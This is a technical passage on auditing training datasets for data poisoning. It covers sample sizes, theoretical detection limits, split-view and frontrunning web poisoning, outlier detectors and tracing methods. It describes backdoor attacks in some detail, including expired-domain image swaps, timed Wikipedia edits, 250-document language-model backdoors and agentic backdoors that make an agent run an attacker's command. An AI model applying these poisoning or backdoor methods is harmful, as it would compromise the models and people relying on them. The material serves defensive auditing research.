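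A much more accurate test can have the same problem. *Salmonella spp. transmission in a vertically integrated poultry operation* describes a study designed to detect infection in 1% of birds. The test caught 88% to 98% of infections and gave false positives at most 1% of the time. At 88% recall, the researchers could calculate a sample size only by assuming no false positives.

### What a finding of zero means

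Suppose the auditor resolves every false alarm and finds no poisons. The same formula then gives an upper limit on the poisoning rate, at 95% confidence:

*p* ≤ 3/(*ns*)

The table applies this to a dataset of 10 million images.

| Images checked, no poisons found | Poisons that could remain, perfect reviewer | Poisons that could remain, 14% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 10,000 | 71,000 |
| 30,000 | 1,000 | 7,100 |
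| 214,000 | 140 | 1,000 |

The 95% confidence level means that if the poisoning rate were above the limit, an audit like this one would find a poison at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean that the dataset is 95% likely to be clean. Animal-health agencies use the term "design prevalence" for the rate that a survey is designed to detect. *Scientific report on the analysis of the 2‐year compulsory intensified monitoring*, which covers scrapie in sheep and goats, points out that a survey with a design prevalence of 10% can find no cases while up to 10% of the animals are infected.

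Medical researchers have the same problem with trials that report no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked and how many patients they studied. In an image audit, thoroughness corresponds to *s* and the number of patients to *n*. An auditor who reports only *n* leaves out *s*, which is the more doubtful of the two.

The limit for a single class can also be much looser than the limit for the whole dataset. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the same rule applies to subgroups. Suppose an auditor checks 300 images from each CIFAR-10 class and finds no poisons. If reviewers recognize every poison they see, the limit is 0.1% for the dataset but 1% for any one class. Under either limit, about 50 poisons could remain, which is enough for some targeted attacks.

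### When an attack needs a fixed number of poisons

The CIFAR-10 limits both come to about 50 images because the auditor checked 6% of the dataset and 6% of each class. What matters for finding a given number of poisons is the fraction of the dataset that the auditor checks. If that fraction is φ and there are *k* poisons, the chance of missing them all is about

(1 − *s*φ)ᵏ

| Poisons in the dataset | Share to check for a 95% chance, perfect reviewer | Share to check, 14% recall |
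|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Impossible |
| 5 | 45% | Impossible |
| 25 | 11% | 81% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 42% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 8.5% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 4.3% |

With 14% recall, reviewers who looked at every image once would still have a 47% chance of missing all five poisons. The dataset would have to contain at least 20 poisons for them to have a 95% chance of flagging at least one.

Some attacks need only one poison, including the dog-versus-fish attack of Shafahi and colleagues. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) studies backdoors planted by a single training example in linear models and in networks built from ReLUs, a common type of unit. A sample audit is almost useless against such an attack, because even a perfect reviewer has to check nearly the whole dataset to be confident of finding the poison.

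When an attack needs a fixed number of poisons, an auditor has to check the same share of the dataset however large it is, so the number of examples to check grows with the dataset. The best evidence for this kind of attack comes from language models. In the main experiments of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. They tried to plant a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

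The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. An auditor who samples documents can't use these percentages as *p* in 3/*p*, because they are shares of the text, not of the documents. As the table shows, the auditor has to read about 1.2% of the documents, which is roughly 143 million tokens for the smaller model and 3.1 billion for the larger. At 250 words a minute and three quarters of a word per token, that would take about 7,100 hours for the smaller model and 155,000 hours for the larger.

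The poisons were text documents, not clean-label images. Each contained a long run of random tokens that an attentive reader might well notice, so a reader's recall could be much higher than 14%. The researchers didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a language model into an assistant, and they left open whether more complex behaviors need more poisons.

Later work suggests that some attacks need more poison than the 250 gibberish documents, so an auditor can't treat 250 as the number that every attack needs. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes an AI agent run a command chosen by the attacker. When they poisoned 0.1% of the 100 billion training tokens, or about 100 million tokens, their largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. The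 attack still had some success at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is slightly more than the 250 documents contained.

It is less clear that image attacks need a fixed number of poisoned images. When Schwarzschild and colleagues enlarged the dataset and kept 1% of it poisoned, some attacks became more successful and others less. If an attack instead needs a fixed percentage, the required sample size, 3/*p*, doesn't grow with the dataset.

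### Sampling by source

Poisons in scraped data may all come from one place, such as a domain that the attacker has bought. This doesn't change the result for a random sample of images, which depends only on how many poisons there are. But it does let the auditor sample each domain separately.

Suppose a dataset has 10 million images from 10,000 domains of very different sizes, and one domain supplies 100 poisons. The table gives the number of images that a perfect reviewer would have to check for a 95% chance of finding at least one poison.

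| Where the 100 poisons are | Random sample of all images | Same number from every domain |
|---|---|---|
| A domain with 100 images, all poisons | 295,000 | 10,000 (1 from each) |
| A domain with 1,000 images | 295,000 | 290,000 (29 from each) |
| A photo site with 100,000 images | 295,000 | Every image in most domains |

Sampling by domain works very well when the attacker has filled a small domain with poisons, because a random sample will usually contain few or no images from that domain. Even with 14% recall, 20 images from each domain would be enough, or 200,000 in total, compared with more than two million for a random sample. Sampling by domain works badly when the attacker has uploaded the poisons to a large site among thousands of ordinary photographs. An attacker who knows the auditor samples by domain can choose the large site, so a cautious auditor would take a few images from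 every domain in addition to the random sample.

When there are too many domains to visit, the auditor can pick some at random and check several images from each. Veterinary surveys work this way because it is easier to test many animals on a few farms than a few animals on many farms. The design in *Preparation for a potential outbreak of bluetongue virus in Ireland* assumes that 5% of herds have the virus and that 30% of the animals in those herds are infected. Testing nine animals per herd is enough to detect an infected herd, and sampling 62 herds is enough to include an infected one, for a total of 558 animals. Since 1.5% of all animals would be infected, a simple random sample would need only about 200 animals.

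The extra animals are necessary because animals from the same herd tend to be alike, so each additional one provides less new information. Stevenson gives a standard correction, the design effect, by which the investigator multiplies the sample size:

*D* = 1 + (*b* − 1)ρ

Here *b* is the number checked in each group, and ρ measures how alike the members of a group are, from 0 (no more alike than any two members of the population) to 1 (identical). If reviewers check 30 images from each chosen domain and ρ is 0.2, *D* is 6.8, so at a 0.01% poisoning rate the audit needs about 204,000 images instead of 30,000. If attackers poison either all of a domain or none of it, ρ is 1, and a perfect reviewer learns no more from 30 of its images than from one.

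### Limits on any detector

A better check than human review would improve these figures, but there are limits on what any check can do. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, consider a detector that has to decide whether a dataset contains backdoor poisons. They assume that the dataset is equally likely to be poisoned or clean and that each example is an independent random draw. Even if the detector knows exactly how clean and poisoned examples are distributed, its error rate is at least

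½(1 − *npd*)

where *np* is the expected number of poisons among the *n* examples and *d* is the distance between the two distributions, from 0 to 1, as in the *ASSET* result. Guessing gives an error rate of 50%.

In the sample of 30,000 images, *np* is 3. If *d* were 0.1, so that poisons looked much like clean images, even the best possible detector would be wrong at least 35% of the time. For an auditor who sees only the reviewers' flags, *d* is the recall minus the false-positive rate, about 0.05, and the same formula gives an error rate of at least 43%. The real rate would be very close to 50%, because the expected difference in flags is far smaller than the chance variation.

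This formula describes a detector designed with knowledge of how the attacker makes the poisons, which a real defender doesn't have. Pichler and colleagues prove that lacking this knowledge can make detection impossible even when the distance between the clean and poisoned distributions is close to 1. They consider a universal detector, which is given the exact clean distribution but not the poisoned one and must work for every pair at least a certain distance apart. If there are infinitely many possible examples, no detector can do better than guessing for every such pair.

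In an extreme case, clean images are equally likely to be any of an enormous number of pictures, and the attacker draws poisons from a secret 0.1% of them. The distance between the clean and poison distributions is 0.999, but every poison is also a possible clean image, so no single image looks suspicious. A detector without access to the secret set could find evidence of poisoning only once pictures began to repeat, which would take a gigantic dataset.

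When the number of possible examples is finite, the theorem gives a minimum dataset size. With a distance of at least 0.999 and an error rate of 10%, a universal detector for images the size of CIFAR-10's would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ images. For a table of flower measurements with a few million possible entries, the minimum is about ten entries. Pichler and colleagues also prove that detection is possible when the number of possible examples is small enough relative to the size of the dataset.

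The CIFAR-10 figure is not an estimate of the sample size a real audit needs. It is based on every possible arrangement of pixels, nearly all of which look like static, and the detector has to handle every clean distribution over them, however unnatural. The attacker may also change labels, which a clean-label attacker can't do. Pichler and colleagues say detectors can still work in specific situations, but only if they make assumptions about the data or the attack.

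In one demonstration, a detector measured a dataset of 150 examples along a single direction. An attacker who knew the direction replaced about half of the examples without changing the distribution of that measurement. The detector's statistical test found nothing unusual, even though the poisons had moved the classifier's decision boundary.

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It argues that a poisoned example can never be exchangeable with clean data, meaning that swapping it with a clean example would make a statistical difference. It also reports a practical test that works on subtle clean-label attacks and rarely flags clean examples. This result concerns attacks that affect a model, which may be why it is more favorable than one that covers every possible distribution. The test needs some clean data, so the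 auditor still has to know what clean data looks like.

Checking the finished model instead of the data doesn't remove these limits. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows that someone who controls training can give many deep networks a backdoor that is statistically undetectable even to a person who can see every weight. An attacker who only supplies images has much less control, so the result doesn't show that a clean-label poison could be as hard to detect in a model.

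## Auditing data scraped from the web

An auditor who can't recognize a poison by looking at it can still check where the file came from and whether it has changed since someone first collected it. These checks matter most for scraped data, because many of the largest image datasets contain links to images rather than the images themselves.

### Datasets made of links

LAION-5B is a list of five billion web addresses with captions. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and distributing them would raise privacy and copyright problems. Anyone training on the dataset downloads the images from the original websites, sometimes years after the maintainers compiled the list. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker can exploit this delay.

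This attack is called split-view poisoning because the maintainers and later users see different images at the same address. The simplest way to carry it out is to buy an expired domain that appears in the dataset's list of addresses. The attacker can then send any image from that domain to anyone who downloads the dataset. The attacker can't change the captions or add addresses to the list, but the list is public, so the attacker can see which captions go with a domain's images before buying it.

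Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets four times, from two data centers on each of two dates in 2022. They counted a domain as expired if none of the four lookups found a record, and then checked whether it was for sale. The table shows five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | Share an attacker could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
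| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M (CC12M) | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | at least 0.12% |
| Conceptual Captions (CC3M) | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |

For $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which is about 41,000 or 75,000 images. Older datasets tend to be more exposed, but COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it came out. Collecting its links had taken nearly a year, so by then 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that could be bought for less than $1,000.

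The attack affects only people who download the images after the domain changes hands. To find out how many do, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset, served no images from them, and logged the requests. They counted a download only when one computer requested at least 90% of the dataset's addresses on those domains. Over six months, an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads.

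### A thousand swapped images

Carlini and colleagues also simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. They trained a CLIP model, which has one network for images and another for text. Training moves each image's feature vector toward its caption's vector and away from the vectors of other captions. To classify a photograph, the user compares its vector with the vectors of captions such as "a photo of an apple" and picks the closest.

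For each of ten classes, researchers replaced 1,000 images whose captions contained the class name with copies of one unrelated photograph. The trained model assigned six of the ten photographs to the intended class. In a second test, the attack made an image-safety filter flag nine of ten harmless photographs as unsafe. Each attack altered 0.00025% of the dataset, so even a reviewer who recognized every poison would have to check about 1.2 million random images for a 95% chance of seeing one of the 1,000 poisons.

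These were not clean-label poisons, because a caption about apples no longer matched its picture. The attackers didn't need to hide the mismatch, since nobody inspects hundreds of millions of images by hand. Software that compares each image with its caption might catch such a swap. It would be less likely to catch an attacker who bought the same domain and served a slightly altered copy of the original apple photograph. Carlini and colleagues didn't test that version of the attack.

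### Edits timed before a snapshot

Other datasets come from snapshots, which are complete copies of a site made at regular intervals. Wikipedia's volunteers undo many malicious edits within minutes, but an edit made just before the site is copied stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning poisoning.

At the time of the study, Wikipedia started a snapshot of its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month, copying the articles in order at a steady pace. The researchers used earlier snapshots to predict when each article would be copied, usually to within about 30 minutes. After allowing for timing errors and for edits that volunteers would undo before the articles were copied, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles. In other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers made no edits themselves,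 and blocked accounts and limits on editing would lower these figures in practice.

Copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 90% of them, because moderators take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. The paper estimates that lengthening the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Neither measure helps if the edit looks correct to the moderators. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the problem, but the paper doesn't say whether they changed the process.

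### What maintainers have fixed

The usual protection against split-view poisoning is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Any change to the file, even to one pixel, almost certainly changes the hash. If the maintainers publish a hash for each image, a downloader can discard any file whose hash doesn't match.

After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M and three parts of LAION-5B added hashes. The researchers also gave img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they logged, an option to check hashes. But three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes, and users of LAION-400M can choose whether to check its hashes.

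Users have a reason not to reject images whose hashes have changed. Of the 3.3 million images originally in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Websites had resized, cropped, re-encoded or otherwise changed the other 1.8 million. Rejecting them would discard mostly harmless images, presumably.

Government agencies now recommend similar precautions. The 2025 edition of NIST AI 100-2, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's report on adversarial machine learning, recommends that data providers publish hashes and that downloaders verify them. In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand issued joint guidance on AI data security that describes split-view and frontrunning poisoning and recommends hashes, digital signatures and provenance records.

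### Checks that don't depend on how an image looks

A hash can reveal only changes made to an image after the hash was computed. If the maintainers had scraped an altered photograph like those in *Poison Frogs*, they would publish the hash of the poisoned file, and every later user who downloaded that file would find that its hash matched. Other checks on a file's history have similar gaps.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses |
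|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic hash | Any change since the maintainers computed it | Images poisoned before that |
| Perceptual hash | A replaced or heavily edited image | Slight alterations |
| Provenance record | An unknown source or a new domain owner | Poisons from a source with a normal history |
| Limit on each source's share | One domain that supplies many images | Poisons spread over many domains |
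| Comparison of two snapshots | Images that changed in between | Poisons present in both |
| Agreement between websites | An image and caption found on only one site | Poisons posted on many sites |

COYO-700M provides a perceptual hash for each image, which stays the same when the image changes only slightly, so checking it avoids discarding millions of resized photographs. Carlini and colleagues reject perceptual hashes as a defense because an attacker can design a different image that produces the same hash. A clean-label attacker may not need to design a matching hash, because the poison already looks almost identical to the original.

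A provenance record lists where and when someone collected an image, and ideally who owned the domain and who uploaded the file. It helps an auditor find images from a domain that has recently changed owners, but it can't show whether the uploader altered the image before uploading it.

Limiting each source's share makes an attack more expensive. If an attack needs 1,000 images and the dataset includes at most 100 from any domain, the attacker has to buy ten domains instead of one. But the limit would also discard most of the images from a large photo site, which hosts many people's pictures on one domain. Limiting each account instead would keep more of those pictures, but an attacker could open more accounts.

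Requiring the same image and caption to appear on several websites would also make poisoning harder, because the attacker would have to place them on each site. Carlini and colleagues suggest this check for general web crawls, which have no trusted original to compare with. It would exclude photographs that appear on only one site, which may be a large share of those on the web.

### Searching old snapshots for an attack

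Carlini and colleagues looked for past attacks by combining domain ownership records with snapshots of the dataset. They compared LAION-400M at its release in 2021 with their own downloads from April and August 2022. By August, 183 million images had changed, on 4.2 million of the dataset's 5.6 million domains. Change was too common to signal an attack by itself, so they looked for domains with both changed images and a new owner.

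They found no such domains in LAION-400M. In CC3M they found one, which a reseller had bought and was using to show advertisements. They reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack.

The CC3M search is the stronger evidence, at least for the domains it covered (those with more than ten images), because the researchers had the original files and could detect any change. For LAION-400M they had only feature vectors of the original images. They counted an image as changed if its similarity to the original fell below 0.99, so they might have missed a slightly altered photograph. The LAION-400M search also stopped in August 2022, so it can't rule out later attacks.

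### No classes and no cheap retraining

Most of the detectors tested on CIFAR-10 need major changes before an auditor can use them on captioned web images, because these images have no fixed classes. A photograph of a frog on a car could have a caption about the frog, the car or the weather. Deep k-NN counts the labels of an image's neighbors, spectral signatures and activation clustering search one class at a time, and SAGE needs verified images from every class.

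An auditor could classify each image with a public encoder, such as the one Dey and Islam used to check labels. But that encoder may also have been trained on scraped images, and any poisons among them could affect the audit.

Retraining also takes much more compute on web-scraped datasets like LAION-400M than on CIFAR-10, where researchers can retrain a model for each of 20 targets. Carlini and colleagues had enough compute to train only one model on LAION-400M, using 16 high-end graphics cards, so they put all 20 of their attacks into the same run.

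### Local outliers in captioned images

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, tested detectors that need no classes. They first trained a CLIP model on the untrusted data, then drew random batches of 2,048 image-caption pairs and checked how isolated each image was from the others in its batch.

One of their measures, the simplified local outlier factor, compares an image's surroundings with those of its neighbors. Let *d*(*q*) be the distance from image *q* to its *k*th nearest neighbor. The score is

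score(*q*) = (1/*k*) Σ *d*(*q*)/*d*(*o*), summed over the *k* nearest neighbors *o*

Huang and colleagues set *k* to 16. Suppose *d* is 0.9 for a suspect image and 0.3 for each of its 16 neighbors. The suspect image scores 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, while an image in an evenly filled region scores about 1. A second measure, dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO), also adjusts for how quickly the number of neighbors grows with distance.

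Poisons with the same trigger usually lie close together, so they would look normal in a neighbor check on the whole dataset. Checking small random batches instead separates them. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, only about one batch in five contains a poison, and very few contain two. A poison's neighbors in its batch are therefore clean images that lie far from it.

But this can't be the whole explanation. At a 5% poisoning rate, a batch contains about 100 poisons, enough to supply all 16 neighbors of any one of them, yet the detector still worked almost perfectly. It failed only at 10%, and raising *k* to 256 fixed that. All of these tests used a patch trigger and mismatched captions.

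Huang and colleagues ran their main tests on CC3M, but they could download only 2.3 million of its image-caption pairs because so many links had expired. The table shows results for the simplified local outlier factor with a ResNet-50 image network.

| Attack | Do captions match the images? | Poisoning rate | AUROC | Clean images flagged when the detector finds 95% of poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
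| Patch | No | 0.01% | 0.9986 | 0.25% |
| Patch, clean-label | Yes | 0.07% | 0.9710 | 11.23% |
| Photo filter | No | 0.1% | 0.9961 | 0.27% |
| Faint overlay | No | 0.1% | 0.9988 | 0.03% |
| One chosen image, no trigger | No | 0.01% | 0.9996 | 0.06% |

Only one attack used matching captions, adding the patch to images whose captions already contained the attacker's chosen word, "banana". It was the hardest to detect in this and every other setup that Huang and colleagues tried. The detection AUROC was 0.90 on CC12M and 0.89 on RedCaps, a third dataset. It was 0.71 with a vision transformer in place of the ResNet-50, although that backdoor worked on only 19% of triggered images. Correct captions probably make these poisons less isolated, because training pulls patched banana images toward the captions of ordinary banana images.

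Poisons are so rare that even a detector with an AUROC of 0.97 can flag far more clean images than poisons. At a poisoning rate of 0.07%, CC3M contained about 1,600 clean-label poisons. To find 95% of them, the detector would flag about 258,000 clean images, or roughly 170 for each poison it found. Nobody could review that many, so the auditor would have to delete all the flagged images.

Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of images with the highest DAO scores and trained a new model. The clean-label backdoor's success rate fell from 95% to 0%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 17.1% to 16.7%. Based on the detector's error rates, more than 80 poisons should have remained, apparently too few to keep the backdoor working. Both models were weak, so a stronger one might lose more accuracy from the deletion.

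Scoring all of CC3M took 15 minutes on four A100 graphics cards. That doesn't include training the first CLIP model, which took about 100 hours on one A100, or retraining on the filtered data. If training time grows in proportion to the number of images, each training run on LAION-400M would take about 18,000 hours on one A100.

The clean-label attack in these tests used a bold 16-by-16 patch of black and white pixels. Huang and colleagues didn't test the small, computed alterations of gradient matching or *Narcissus*, which may leave an image much closer to its neighbors. The one adaptive attacker they tested controlled the training and tried to lower the poisons' outlier scores, but the detector found those poisons even more easily. Someone who posts images on the web doesn't control the training, and would have to make the images themselves less isolated.

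### A backdoor nobody planted

Huang and colleagues also ran their detector on the ordinary CC3M dataset. Many of the highest-scoring images were placeholders with the message "this image is no longer available", still paired with the captions of the missing pictures. Removing such images can only help, which may partly explain why deleting 10% of the data did so little harm.

They also found 798 copies of similar birthday-cake pictures with the same caption, and suspected that a model trained on them would treat the cake as a trigger. They searched for a pattern that would make their model match other images to the cake caption, and found one that worked on 92% of ImageNet test images. With a public model trained on CC12M, another pattern worked on 99% of images.

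A model can be vulnerable to computed patterns even without a backdoor, so Huang and colleagues ran the same search for "great white shark". Those patterns worked only 45% and 13% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the cake search started from a picture of a cake and the shark searches started from random noise. The cake may still be a real accidental backdoor. An auditor who found it couldn't tell from the images alone whether someone had planted it.

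### Tracing an error back to the poisons

If a poison passes every check and the attack succeeds, the input that the model got wrong gives the auditor new evidence. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) uses that input to trace the error back to the training examples responsible.

One method for tracing a model's error to poisoned data groups the training examples by their effect on the model's weights, because a single poison often has too little effect to measure. It then uses a fast form of unlearning, which makes a model forget chosen examples without full retraining, to identify groups that didn't cause the error. It discards those groups, divides the remaining examples into new groups, and repeats until only the suspected poisons are left.

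Shan and colleagues tested their tracing method on three dirty-label and three clean-label attacks, across image and malware classification. In every case, at least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisons, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisons. They aimed for few false positives because a trace could lead someone to accuse an innocent data supplier.

The tracer needs the model, the training procedure, all of the training data, and the exact input and wrong output. It assumes that poisons make up no more than half of the dataset, and it finds only the ones that caused that error. The auditor also has to know that the output was wrong. A targeted attack may never be discovered if the only affected input is a bag that passes through a scanner.

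### Measuring each example's influence

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, can also search for the attacked input. An influence estimate measures how much a training example contributed to one prediction. A common version, TracIn, uses copies of the model saved during training, called checkpoints:

influence = Σ η ⟨*g*ᵢ, *g*ₜ⟩, summed over the checkpoints

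Here *g*ᵢ is the gradient of the training example, *g*ₜ is the gradient of the test input with the model's predicted label, and η is the learning rate divided by the batch size. The product is large when training on the example pushes the model toward that prediction.

Gradient-based influence estimates can miss examples the model already fits well, because their gradients are so small that they appear to have no influence. Clean-label backdoor poisons can be examples of this kind, as Turner and colleagues' stamped automobile images were. Hammoudeh and Lowd correct for this by ignoring the gradients' lengths and comparing only their directions.

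Suppose the test input's gradient has length 1. A clean image's gradient has length 10 and a cosine of 0.1 with the test gradient, while a poison's has length 0.5 and a cosine of 0.9. Their dot products with the test gradient are 1.0 and 0.45, so the clean image ranks first. Dividing by the gradient lengths leaves only the cosines, and the poison ranks first. In one test with 150 planted examples among 10,000 others, normalization of this kind improved the area under the precision-recall curve by up to 25 times.

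To find an attack's target, Hammoudeh and Lowd look for test inputs with an unusual number of highly influential training examples. An attacked prediction depends heavily on a few examples instead of slightly on many, as most predictions do. Their method found up to 100% of the malicious examples without flagging any clean ones. It needs no verified clean data, but the auditor has to choose which inputs to check, and the developer must have saved checkpoints during training.

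### Tracing at web scale

The amount of computation required could be a serious obstacle for large models. When Shan and colleagues tried an older influence method on ImageNet, it hadn't finished after 15 days on four graphics cards. LAION-400M has more than 300 times as many images as ImageNet. The correction in Hammoudeh and Lowd's method adds little computation, but the method still requires a gradient for every training example at every checkpoint.

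Web data also contains far more pictures of some subjects than of others. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that both tracing methods performed worse when the training data was unbalanced.

After tracing the poisons, the developer can delete them and retrain the model, or try to avoid retraining. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes a method that starts from one affected input, finds the training examples responsible, and applies unlearning to remove their effect from the model.

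The traced examples could also supply the two verified poisons that Han and colleagues need for SAGE. If 98.4% of traced examples are poisons, two chosen at random would both be poisons about 97% of the time.

Provenance records become much more useful at this stage. If most of the traced images came from one domain, the auditor can look up when the domain changed owners and remove every image downloaded from it after that date, including any poisons the trace missed. To make this possible, the developer must have recorded the source and download date of every image before anyone knew there was a problem.
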